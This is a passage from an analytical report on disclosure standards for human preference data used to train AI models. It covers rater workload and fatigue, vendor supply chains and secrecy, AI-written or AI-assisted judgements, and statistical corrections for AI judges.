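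Extra work from the same people soon adds little. However many judgements 20 raters make, the effective number of judgements can't exceed 20 divided by ρ, which is 400 in this example. Doubling each rater's workload from 500 to 1,000 would raise the effective number from 385 to only about 393. Hiring another 20 raters to do 500 each would raise it to about 770.

Judgements of the same prompt also resemble one another, because one of the two answers may simply be better. If every prompt receives *k* judgements, and those judgements have their own correlation, a simple version of the formula adds the two effects:

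design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ for raters + (k − 1) × ρ for prompts

Suppose 200 raters each make 50 judgements across 500 prompts, so every prompt gets 20. If the correlation for prompts is 0.10, the design effect rises from 3.45 to 5.35 and the effective number of judgements falls to about 1,870. This adjustment matters when a producer makes claims about prompts in general, not just the 500 it used.

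The true value of ρ depends on the task. It should be close to zero when competent raters check sums and could be much higher when they judge religious advice. It also depends on which result is being estimated, because raters may differ greatly in how much they like long answers but hardly at all in which of two models they prefer. Anyone can estimate ρ if the producer releases the judgements with an anonymous code for each rater. Otherwise, the producer should publish ρ for the main results.

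Small teams can still produce useful data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a project in which fewer than 20 trained people, including some of the paper's authors, produced about 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week. The project combined their work with AI labelling to build a far larger dataset, and the researchers credit the human work with most of the gain in their reward models' performance. A small team is easier to train and may apply rules more consistently. The design effect is a problem only if the producer wants to generalize beyond the team.

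*Hotter and Colder* (2025), which presents a dataset of Icelandic blog comments, reports that its 170 raters made a mean of 113.7 judgements each and a median of 27.5. The gap shows that some raters did far more than others, but not how much the busiest ones did. Reporting the maximum and the share of judgements made by the busiest 10% of raters would show that. AAPOR doesn't ask how a study's coders divided the work, so these would be new disclosure items.

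A cap on each rater's workload would guarantee readers a minimum effective sample size. With a cap of 100 judgements and ρ at 0.05, the design effect from raters can't exceed 5.95, so 10,000 judgements must be worth at least 1,680 independent ones. But the producer would have to recruit and train more people, each of whom would have less practice. The producer should say whether it set a cap and, if so, what the cap was and whether anyone exceeded it.

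### Tiredness and earlier work

The Setswana study shows how an overall score can hide a decline in agreement. The three students labelled seven batches of 500 tweets. Their agreement score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The sharpest fall, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches, around the time of the students' end-of-term tests. The score for the whole dataset was 0.76, which is conventionally considered "excellent".

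Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that two of the students began to label without much thought, because their runs of identical labels grew longer as the work went on, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is weak evidence, since the mix of labels in the finished dataset would produce runs of about 1.6 by chance if the tweets came in random order.

The strongest pattern was in the timing. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, their agreement was 0.98. When more than a day separated the first and last labels, it was 0.65. The researchers think academic pressure made the students spread out their work, which lowered agreement. But when the students worked at the same time, they might also have been sitting together and comparing notes, which the platform couldn't prevent even though it didn't show them one another's labels.

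Drift can occur as a shift between sessions rather than a steady decline. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, had two people label how sentences struck them and secretly repeated 80 items for each. They repeated their own label on 61 and 67 of the 80. One person's rate of "annoying" labels was higher in the second batch, done on a different day, but stayed flat within each batch. Because the items came in random order, the shift affected all types of sentence about equally and distorted comparisons between them less.

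None of these raters compared AI answers, so the figures may not carry over to preference data. Producers could check this using their own records. They could also publish the dates and rater agreement for each batch, the longest time anyone worked in a day and, where privacy allows, the time of each judgement.

Earlier projects can also change how people judge, an effect survey researchers call *panel conditioning*. A survey respondent may learn, for example, that answering "yes" leads to more questions. A rater who has spent months following guidelines that favor short answers might carry that preference into the next project without noticing. Experience can also help, since practised raters know how the task works.

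AAPOR requires researchers who use a panel to disclose on request how long members have belonged and how many invitations they get each month. They must also say whether taking part in another study made anyone ineligible. A dataset producer could report how many similar projects its raters had done, and whether any had already judged the same prompts or models. Producers may not be able to find this out. The writer at Mercor, for example, never learned whose AI she was training on her first project, because managers referred only to "the client". A producer that can't find out should state that its raters' earlier work is unknown.

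### Disturbing material

Some raters have to read or listen to material that most people would avoid. *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (Down, 2026) reports that Scale AI paid people to transcribe pornographic soundtracks through Outlier, which advertised for experts in fields such as medicine and physics. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Kenyans who do low-paid work on AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots, and have organised through the Data Labelers Association.

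Employers may offer little help. Only 23% of the workers in the American survey had health insurance through their employer, and their access to mental health benefits was limited or non-existent, according to the survey report.

The main reason to protect these raters is their welfare, but exposure can also distort the data. Suppose 50 raters give a set of violent prompts an average harm score of 80 and another 50 give it 60, for an overall average of 70. If half of the stricter group leave because the work is too upsetting, the average falls to about 67, though nobody has changed their mind. Raters who stay might also score the material lower as they get used to it.

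Under AAPOR's Code, researchers must avoid harming participants and let them skip any question or withdraw, but they don't have to publish what protections they offered. The right to skip is worth less to paid raters if they lose money by using it, so a producer should say whether raters could refuse an item without losing pay or future work. It should also disclose what kinds of harmful material raters saw, whether it warned them before they accepted the job, and any limit on daily exposure. If it offered counselling, it should say who paid for it and whether raters could still use it after the project ended.

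## Contractors and subcontractors between the developer and the rater

A producer that hires a vendor learns most of what it knows about its raters from that vendor, which may itself have hired someone else. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI developers, has drafted a list of questions for companies that buy data work, called the *Transparency Template*. According to its notes, a managed vendor may use its own staff, bring in subcontractors or post the tasks on a crowd platform. A typical *vendor chain* (the companies and platforms between the producer and the raters) therefore consists of a managed vendor followed by a platform or a local outsourcing firm. Some chains are longer. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens.

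### What gets lost on the way

| Who | What they usually know | What they may not pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Purpose of the data; price paid to the vendor | Its own name and the purpose, to raters |
| Managed vendor | Subcontractors; corrections made before delivery | Subcontractors' names and the uncorrected work, to the developer |
| Platform or local firm | Raters' identity, location and pay; suspensions | Most of this, to the vendor and the developer |
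| Rater | Hours really worked; confusing instructions; help from other people or AI | Nearly all of it, because of confidentiality agreements |

Pay is easy to misreport. If a developer pays $30 an hour, of which the vendor keeps $12 and a local firm $10, the rater gets $8. Publishing the $30 figure would mislead readers about who was likely to accept the work. Rates can also vary by country within a project. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found that one task, in which workers photographed their own identity documents, paid $25 in the United States, $9 in Brazil and $7 in India.

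*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) warns that paying by the task may encourage speed, while a flat rate with quality measures may encourage better work. Dias describes Brazilians who checked posts for Meta through the vendor Appen, at about $0.10 a post. They had to judge 40 an hour, or one every 90 seconds, and often turned to ChatGPT for help. Appen and Meta declined to answer her questions about the work.

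A company's name may not show where its data work is done. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 firms whose data work spans 43 African countries. Some outsourcing firms describe their work only as "call centre services", and firms often change their names.

Managed vendors commonly help clients refine the instructions for raters, so the version a developer publishes may differ from the one raters followed. Vendors also correct raters' work before delivering it, and the client normally receives only the corrected version.

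Developers may not know how often a vendor replaces its raters. Pidoux and colleagues surveyed 81 African data workers, nearly all of them content moderators. Of the 63 who gave their contract length, 15 had contracts of less than three months. A union distributed the survey, and most respondents had already lost their jobs, so these workers may not be typical. Employers renewed many of the contracts, so a short contract doesn't necessarily mean that the rater was replaced.

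A client or platform may reject work or leave it unpaid. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions clients on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who rejected legitimate work in bulk to get more labour for free. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform who earned $20 to $30, then lost the account and received nothing. A dataset's producer should report whether it kept judgements from rejected or unpaid work. If it removed them, it should report how many and why, as it would for any other filter.

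Rothschild and colleagues interviewed 52 people who had commissioned data work and found that these clients often had naive ideas about who the workers were. But clients sometimes know a great deal. A Kenyan who worked for the outsourcing firm Sama told Arends that she used Meta's own software, which tracked her productivity and bathroom breaks. A producer that reports a fact as unknown should therefore also say whether it asked.

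### The SOMO map

In March 2026, SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that studies multinational companies, published Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. Using media reports, trade union statements and company publications, Silva found at least 30 vendors supplying Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Eighteen had links to Amazon, and 15 each to Google and Microsoft.

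Silva calls the map "likely incomplete", and the counts may partly reflect how much journalists have written about each company. Twenty of the 30 vendors are based in the United States, but many firms like these recruit worldwide, so a vendor's address is weak evidence of where its raters live. The map also links vendors to companies rather than to datasets.

SOMO contacted all five companies and two vendors, Appen and Scale AI, before publishing. Amazon pointed to its supply chain standards, which require suppliers to provide safe conditions and treat workers with respect. Appen said new pay rates gave all its contributors at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI said its contributors chose when to work and earned at least the minimum wage, but it did not confirm that it worked for Amazon. None of the replies Silva quotes would help a reader connect a vendor with a dataset.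 She also writes that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. Dias cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on openness, as evidence of the same general pattern.

Cloud providers can also act as intermediaries. Amazon's cloud marketplace recommends vendors to its customers, and Silva reports that Amazon screens these vendors for security and checks whether their employees sign confidentiality agreements. She found no sign that it checks working conditions. A small developer that hired raters this way could truthfully say that Amazon had screened its vendor, and readers might assume that the screening covered the raters' working conditions.

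### Meta's stake in Scale AI

A vendor can change owners in the middle of a project. In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang (Metz, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, 2025). Meta, a customer since 2019, said in a statement that the two companies would "deepen the work we do together producing data for AI models" (Axios, *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake*, 2025). Any other developer with a project at Scale AI that month then depended on a vendor partly owned by a competitor.

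Scale AI tried to reassure its customers. In *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised that Meta would get no access to Scale AI's internal systems or its customers' confidential information. Wang kept a seat on the board, subject to rules on conflicts of interest. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, said in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta had no "preferential access".

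Some customers left anyway, though not necessarily because of the deal. OpenAI told Metz that it had already been winding down its work with Scale AI because it needed more specialised data, yet just after the deal OpenAI's finance chief had signalled that the company would stay. Silva writes that Google "announced" it would leave, but according to heise online's *After Meta entry*, Google declined to comment on the report. In December 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still listed OpenAI and Google among the labs that Scale AI's team served. Eighteen months after the deal, an outsider could not easily tell whether either company still used Scale AI's raters.

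If Scale AI's raters were comparing a Meta model with a Google one, readers would want to know about Meta's stake in the company, even though nothing above shows that the deal changed any judgements. AAPOR's rules cover the sponsor, the original funder and whoever did the work, but not who owns the firm that did it. Readers can look up the owners if they know the vendor's name and the dates of the work. For example, a reader who knows that NVIDIA used Scale AI can find out that NVIDIA had also invested in it.

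### How a change of vendor can change the data

Developers also switch vendors for ordinary commercial reasons. In 2024, Google ended its contract with Appen, whose workers had been training the model now called Gemini, and said new suppliers would take over. Sama laid off more than 1,000 people in Nairobi in April 2026 after Meta ended its work there. A company can also bring the work in-house. Stan (2026) reported in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that Meta had drafted engineers to label data.

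Suppose that raters at one vendor choose the longer of two answers 70% of the time, and raters at another do so 50% of the time. If the first vendor handles 80% of the work in spring and 20% in autumn, the overall rate of choosing the longer answer will fall from 66% to 54%, even though no rater's preferences have changed. A developer that had rewritten its guidelines over the summer might think the new guidelines had caused the drop.

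The developer could avoid this mistake by giving both vendors some of the same pairs to judge. With 500 shared pairs, the margin of error on the difference between the vendors would be about 6 points, or more if a few raters made most of the judgments, so a gap of 20 points would be obvious.

NVIDIA's two vendors worked on different prompts, so their figures don't show how much the vendor mattered. Studies of other tasks have compared vendors more directly. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) had four annotation companies and workers on Mechanical Turk outline surgical instruments in the same images. The companies were cheaper and produced no spam, while about 20% of the Mechanical Turk work was spam.

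Rädsch and colleagues compared each company's work before and after its internal checks. With detailed instructions, the checks left the median quality score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Improving the instructions helped more. A statement that "the vendor checked every label" may therefore mean little unless the producer also reports how many labels the checkers changed and whether the changes improved them.

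Crowd platforms can differ just as sharply. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes running the same survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with the same location and approval-rate requirements. The researchers' checks flagged 8% of the 50 Prolific participants as using AI, and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small, but the gap is far too large to be chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants, and none on Prolific, also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together.

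Other comparisons found smaller differences. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) reports five rounds of the same test on each of the two platforms. Average scores for different kinds of video were closely correlated (0.96), but Prolific viewers gave frozen frames significantly lower scores. Similarly, two groups of raters could agree on nearly all AI answers and still rate one type, such as refusals, quite differently.

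Differences between platforms are often hard to explain. In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* (2023), raters from Prolific and from a university ranked computer-generated voices in the same order, despite large demographic differences. But all the Prolific ratings came from only nine people, compared with 90 at the university, and the researchers warn that changing the platform can change many other things.

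Two vendors may also share raters. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) asked crowd workers about their experiences with long-running studies. Only 63% of the experiences that workers on the platform Toloka reported were on Toloka, and most of the rest were on Prolific or Mechanical Turk. A producer that hires a second vendor to check the first might therefore get some of the same raters.

### Partnership on AI's questions about workers

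Partnership on AI's template mainly covers how companies treat data workers, but several of its questions would also help a reader judge the data. It has one set of questions for each project team and another for the company as a whole.

| Topic | AAPOR's rules | Partnership on AI's template |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | What participants received | Whether it is above a living wage and covers training and reading time |
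| Instructions | The full text | Whether workers received them, and how the team tested them |
| Rejected work | Quality checks and exclusions | Whether workers are paid for all completed work and can contest a rejection |
| Employment | No equivalent | Shares hired directly, contracted, or supplied by a vendor or platform |
| Suppliers | Name of the company that supplied the sample | How the company monitors its vendors, but not their names |
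| Selection | Population, sampling frame and recruitment | How the team matches workers' skills to tasks |

Unpaid reading time affects data quality as well as worker welfare, because raters who earn nothing while they read long guidelines have a reason to skim them. The template also asks whether the team runs a pilot, how workers can raise questions and how the team collects their feedback. If raters can report a confusing instruction in the first week, the producer may avoid months of bad data.

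Other questions in the template have little to do with the data. They cover who pays for workers' computers, what support is available to people who see traumatising content, what information the company collects about workers and whether a suspended platform worker can appeal. These questions protect people survey rules weren't written for, since most survey respondents give an interviewer a few minutes and don't rely on surveys to pay their rent.

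The template has two weaknesses as a guide to a particular dataset. First, it asks for the shares of employees, contractors and platform workers across the whole company. A company could truthfully report that it employed 90% of its data workers directly, even if platform workers had produced all of one dataset. Second, it recommends that project teams report to a central office inside the company, so the most useful answers might never reach the public. It is also only a draft for public comment. AAPOR's rules on selection and the template's questions about working conditions would complement each other well if producers applied both to each dataset.

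### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have some good reasons to keep their vendors' names private. A contract with a firm that supplies only radiologists could reveal a planned medical product. Google was reportedly leaving Scale AI to keep Meta from learning its strategy and priorities. Vendors under confidentiality agreements may also have access to a client's internal tools and private data, so publishing their names would show attackers which companies to target. It could also help people who trade in rater accounts find valuable projects.

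The risk that competitors will hire away a vendor's trained raters is a weaker reason to keep the vendor's name secret. The raters in *In Crowd Veritas* already worked on several platforms, so secrecy does little to retain them.

Some details should be handled carefully to protect workers, since an office that reviews violent or political material could attract threats if its address were public. But secrecy also harms workers. In the African survey, 42 of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work mentioned strict confidentiality agreements, and 52 feared reprisals for speaking up. The Sama worker told Arends that after a Swedish newspaper reported on Meta's glasses, people at work began looking for the leaker.

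Wangari and Vaidyanathan's *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce* quotes experts who say that clients' contracts often limit what vendors can say, so even a willing vendor may be unable to answer questions. A disclosure rule should therefore apply to the producer, which can agree to different terms when it signs the contract.

Some AI producers have named their vendors. NVIDIA named its two, and *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a Polish preference dataset, names its contractor, KODA.AI, and says the firm was chosen through competitive tender. The commercial reasons for secrecy also weaken once the product is on sale, so AI producers could name their vendors after a delay, much as AAPOR allows for the release of data.

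### What to publish if the name stays secret

The simplest substitute for naming the vendor is to describe it by type and country, such as "a crowd platform, with raters in Kenya and the Philippines". The country should be where the raters work, since many vendors have American headquarters. This would help readers understand who gave the judgements, but they couldn't look up the vendor's owners or its record on other projects.

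A producer could also mark every judgement with a code, such as "vendor A" or "vendor B". Rädsch and colleagues did not have permission to name their four companies, but they could still publish how the companies differed. With codes in a preference dataset, anyone could compare the vendors' raters, or leave out one vendor's judgements and see whether the result changed. A producer should use the same codes across its datasets so that readers can tell when a vendor appears again. Codes don't help compare vendors if one vendor supplied everything, and they can't reveal a conflict of interest. The producer could disclose any conflict separately by stating whether the vendor, or any large investor in it, makes a model that the raters judged.

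Confidential disclosure to an auditor would cover the most sensitive facts. The auditor could read the contracts, speak to raters and confirm where they worked without publishing the vendor's name. Fairwork (2025), a research project that assesses working conditions, published a similar assessment of a data-work company called HITL, which changed some of its policies in response. Fairwork usually interviews both workers and managers, so it doesn't have to rely on the vendor's own account.

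Readers would have to trust the auditor, and vendors may dispute its judgements. Scale AI told SOMO that Fairwork's evaluation was "overly subjective in key areas". A dataset auditor could avoid many such disputes by asking only factual questions, such as which firm paid the raters and how many left before the project ended.

AAPOR requires survey researchers to name the company that supplied the sampling frame and to say so when a vendor has not provided a required detail. If AI producers adopted this rule, they should name every company from the first vendor down to the one that pays the raters, because a subcontractor may have recruited all of them. Otherwise, they should say what they could not find out. A disclosure might read, "Our vendor hired two local firms, in Kenya and the Philippines. We asked what they paid the raters, and the vendor declined to tell us."

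## Judgements written or assisted by AI

Even a producer that can name every company in its vendor chain may not know whether a person made each judgement. A *synthetic judgement* is a preference, rating or answer that an AI model produces in place of a person. Some producers openly add synthetic judgements to enlarge a dataset, and many use AI models to judge other models' answers. In other projects, people review judgements that a model has suggested, or raters consult a chatbot and tell nobody. These practices affect the data differently, but the same entry, such as "A is better", can appear in the released file in every case.

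### AI labels that producers add openly

To label a pair of answers, a producer gives a model the prompt, both answers and instructions, and records its choice. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, an AAPOR task force report, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) say that models approach or match people on some labelling tasks at much lower cost. They describe one system that turned telephone survey transcripts into data and recorded 97% of the multiple-choice answers correctly. The task suited a model because the answers were already in the transcripts.

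A model can also find themes that people miss. Velutharambath and colleagues had two people look for themes in 127 written answers and gave a model the same task. The people found 26 themes, and the model's output added two more. The researchers named the model and published its prompt, so others can repeat the exercise.

AI labels are also often more consistent than human ones. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found this for labels of emotion in text. But consistent labels can still be wrong, for example if a model misreads sarcasm the same way every time.

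AI labels are hardest to defend when they replace the answers of people whose views differ. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested 14 models in this role on two American surveys in *Necessary for What?*. They gave each model some of a real person's answers, usually with a demographic profile, and asked it to predict the person's other answers. The predictions made groups look more alike than they were. The models kept differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply between religious and ethnic groups.

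The researchers also gave models the profile of a randomly chosen person alongside the real person's answers. The differences between groups mostly followed the profile in the prompt. A model told that someone is Catholic may therefore answer as it expects Catholics to answer, even if that person's own answers suggest otherwise. If a producer with no raters over 65 generated their judgements with a model, it would get the model's idea of older people, and nothing in the dataset could show whether that idea was right.

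A model that labels 10,000 pairs raises the design effect, just as one person labelling them all would. Running the model again reduces random variation in its choices but doesn't add an independent rater, so a count of human judgements is more informative than a total that includes the model's.

### AI models as judges

When a producer uses a model as a judge, the model's errors go straight into the published score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Its reported score depends on the true one as follows:

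reported score = 0.9 × share right + 0.3 × share wrong

If half of a model's answers are right, the judge reports 60%. If 20% are right, it reports 42%, and if 80% are right, it reports 78%. A real gap of 60 points between two models would shrink to 36.

A producer that knows the error rates can reverse the formula by subtracting 0.3 from the reported score and dividing by 0.6, which turns 60% back into 50%. Usually it has to estimate the rates by having people label some of the answers, which adds uncertainty to the result. The rates may also differ between the models under test. If a judge is more lenient towards answers in its own style, error rates measured on one model's answers will give the wrong correction for another's.

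### People who review an AI's suggestions

People tend to accept the labels they are shown, so giving a person the final say may not remove a model's influence. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowd workers to tag extracts from community conversations, including discussions of health and vaccines in New York. Five people read each extract. Some worked unaided, while others saw tags suggested by a model, which they could accept or ignore.

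The majority vote of unaided workers included 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had chosen, compared with 81% to 87% among workers who saw the suggestions. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five workers applied rose from 8% to as much as 38%, reached when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance. Telling workers that the tags came from AI made little difference to how helpful they found them. The suggestions made workers more confident but no faster, though aided workers also had an extra question to answer.

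The choice of labels changed GPT-4's apparent ability. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels people made after seeing its suggestions. The choice also changed the findings about New Yorkers. The tag for people who based their vaccine decisions on data appeared four times in the unaided labels and 19 times in the assisted ones.

The unaided workers often disagreed with one another, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been improvements. The experiment shows that people moved towards the model's suggestions, but not whether they were right to do so. A reader who saw only the higher agreement, however, would probably think the task was clearer or the workers were better.

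In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had planted errors among these figures, so they knew the correct answers. People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that broke the definitions in the instructions. A human check may therefore remove obvious mistakes but miss those that require thought.

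Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference either.

Participants' attitude to AI was the best predictor of their performance. Those who viewed it favourably overlooked more errors. More than half of the participants had not taken the attitude survey, and their results resembled those of the AI enthusiasts. This gives producers another reason to ask raters about their attitude to AI.

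Neither experiment involved choosing between two chatbot answers. Still, a rater who sees that a model chose answer A can accept that choice instead of working through a hard comparison.

### Raters who use AI without saying so

In an early study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated undisclosed AI use at about 30% on a text summarisation task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste reduced this use by about half.

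In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) report that 34% of participants from an online platform said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. The survey had around 800 participants from Prolific, according to Zulkey (2024) in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*. Fewer than 10% said they used AI very often, so the share of AI-written answers was probably well below 34%. Many used AI when they found the instructions unclear, which a producer can address by writing clearer ones.

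Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that AI answers were more alike and more positive than answers people had written before ChatGPT existed. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) also warns of artificial consistency between answers. If several raters paste in the same chatbot's explanation for preferring an answer, they will seem to have reached the same view independently.

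Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers from August 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 100 had collected free text from crowd workers, and 44 of those 100 had seen answers they believed AI had written. The 44 is a count of researchers, so it doesn't show how many answers were affected. Twelve of the 44 kept such answers in their data with a label, and six kept some without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 also said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

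Both the 34% and the 44 out of 100 concern free text. Someone who only has to click on A or B has less to gain from a chatbot. The best evidence on clicks comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, which covers 408 weekly ChatGPT users who shared their chat histories and Prolific records. Although 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. About half of those AI-assisted submissions, or roughly one in 200 of all submissions, involved choices, ratings or exact answers. The true rate could be higher, because most of these people also used other AI services, or lower, because weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on AI more than other participants do.

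A rate of 1% would do little harm if the assisted submissions were spread evenly across workers. If people were split equally between A and B, and 1% of judgements copied a model that always chose A, the result would be 50.5% for A. But 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. In a dataset like Anthropic's early one, where each of the 20 busiest raters supplied about 4% of the data, two raters who copied that model would raise the result to 54%. They probably wouldn't lose any pay for it. Researchers had explicitly banned AI in 60 of the assisted submissions they later approved or rejected, and they approved all 60.

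Software can also take part with no person involved. A 2025 paper by Westwood showed that AI answers can pass the usual survey checks (abstract in DC Sociological Society, *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025). Rothschild, Barari and colleagues respond in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that passing one survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform that tracks its members. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

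Prolific also paid for a study of how often this happens. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as AI-generated, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In a test, Prolific's detector made no mistakes on 125 AI responses and 124 human ones. A detector with a false-alarm rate of about 2% could still pass this test, so the few responses flagged at the 12 companies could all have come from people. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the study because Prolific hasn't released the detector.

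### Estimating AI use without known answers

Detectors that analyse writing style need text, so they cannot check judgements recorded only as clicks. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that patterns across all of a respondent's answers can help detect AI use. This approach might work for datasets where raters explain their choices.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues propose a method for data that consists only of raters' choices. The producer has a model judge the same pairs, then groups the pairs by the model's choice. Within each group, the producer checks whether two raters agree more often on the same pair than on two different pairs.

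Suppose a model chooses A on every pair in a group, and two careful raters each choose A on 70% of them. If the raters' choices were unrelated, they would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). They actually agree 73% of the time, because they tend to depart from the model on the same pairs. Their score is the difference, 0.15. A rater who copies the model always chooses A, so they agree with a careful rater 70% of the time whether or not the two are judging the same pair, and their score is zero.

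The method works best if the producer's model resembles the one that raters copy. It can catch raters who click at random or copy a model, but it can't reliably catch those who mix their own view with the model's in more complicated ways. The researchers tested it on simulated cheaters added to real datasets. A rater who sincerely agreed with the model every time would also score zero, so the score is better suited to estimating contamination across a dataset than to banning individuals.

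### AAPOR's rules and its task force's framework

AAPOR's 2026 Code counts only human beings as participants, so anyone who includes AI-generated responses in a supposed study of public opinion must identify them as such. Researchers must not call such data a "poll" or "survey", because these words imply that the data came mainly from people.

If a study combines human and AI-generated responses, the researcher must say so, explain how the AI responses were generated and state how many responses came from people. For any use of AI in collecting or processing data, the researcher must state what the AI did and at what stage people validated its work, or say that this is unknown. If AI coded the data, the researcher must name the system and describe the rules it followed.

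An AI producer that followed the same principle wouldn't write that "people prefer" model A when another model had made most of the choices.

The task force sets out two levels of disclosure. The required level covers the AI's task, a short description in plain language, any human checks and the number of human respondents. It applies when AI interviews people, answers in their place, or cleans, labels or models the data. The second level is for anyone who wants to reproduce the work. It includes the model's name and version, the dates of use, the prompts, any unusual settings, any extra training and known biases. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues urge journals to make this level a condition of publication. They accept that researchers who use a vendor's tool may not know all these details, in which case they should say so.

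The framework doesn't generally require disclosure when AI helps write survey questions, because readers can inspect the questions. That exemption would not suit preference data well, because prompts are supposed to represent what users ask, and a reader can't tell from a prompt whether a user or a model wrote it.

The framework also does not prescribe how people should check the AI's work, since the right method depends on the task. A producer could therefore comply by reporting that a researcher had looked over some of the labels. Readers need a more structured check to find out how accurate the labels are.

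### Correcting AI labels with human ones

Suppose a model judges 10,000 pairs and prefers A in 62% of them. The producer picks 500 of the pairs at random and has people judge them without seeing the model's choices. On those 500, the model prefers A in 61% and the people in 54%. The model has overstated support for A by 7 points, so the producer adjusts the overall figure by that amount:

corrected result = AI result overall + (human result − AI result on the checked pairs)

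62% + (54% − 61%) = 55%

Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference*. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased even if the model is biased. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends it as an alternative to searching for a perfect judge.

The producer could report the human figure of 54%, but with 500 judgements its margin of error would be about 4.4 points. If the model and the people disagreed on 15% of the checked pairs, the corrected figure would have a margin of about 3.5 points, roughly what 800 human judgements would give. If they disagreed on 31%, the margin would be about 4.9 points, wider than with the human judgements alone. A refined version of the formula avoids this by giving the model less weight when it predicts human judgements poorly.

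The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The producer chose the checked pairs at random. If it checked only the easy ones, the 7-point gap would say little about the rest. It can check difficult pairs more often if it knows each pair's chance of selection and adjusts for it, as *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes.
- The same model, version and prompt produced all the AI labels.
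- The human judgements are what the producer wants to measure. If the checkers are 20 contractors, the corrected figure estimates what those contractors would have said about all 10,000 pairs, and the margins above don't cover differences between them and other people.
- The checkers worked independently of AI. If they had copied the model on half of the pairs, the human figure would have been 57.5% and the corrected result 58.5%.
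- The subset is large enough for the usual margin of error to be reliable, and the producer fixed its size in advance. Someone who keeps checking pairs until the result looks good can't use the ordinary margin. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method for producers who want to decide as they go.

An overall correction can also hide differences between groups. The model might be accurate on British prompts but overstate support for A by 14 points on Indian ones. To report results by country, the producer would need a random subset from each.

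The formula corrects the average but not the individual labels. This is enough for an evaluation that reports one percentage, but a reward model trained on the 10,000 pairs would still learn from a dataset in which A wins 62% of the time.

### Disclosure items for AI involvement

A single figure for the "synthetic share" of a dataset would be ambiguous, because each record has several fields. A person may have written the prompt and chosen the winner while a model wrote the explanation. The table shows how a producer might fill in the items for an imaginary dataset.

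| Disclosure item | Example |
|---|---|
| Synthetic share of each field | Prompts: none. Choices: 80%. Explanations: 100%. |
| Model and version | Name and exact version, used from 3 to 9 March |
| Prompt and settings | Full text, with the order of the two answers randomised |
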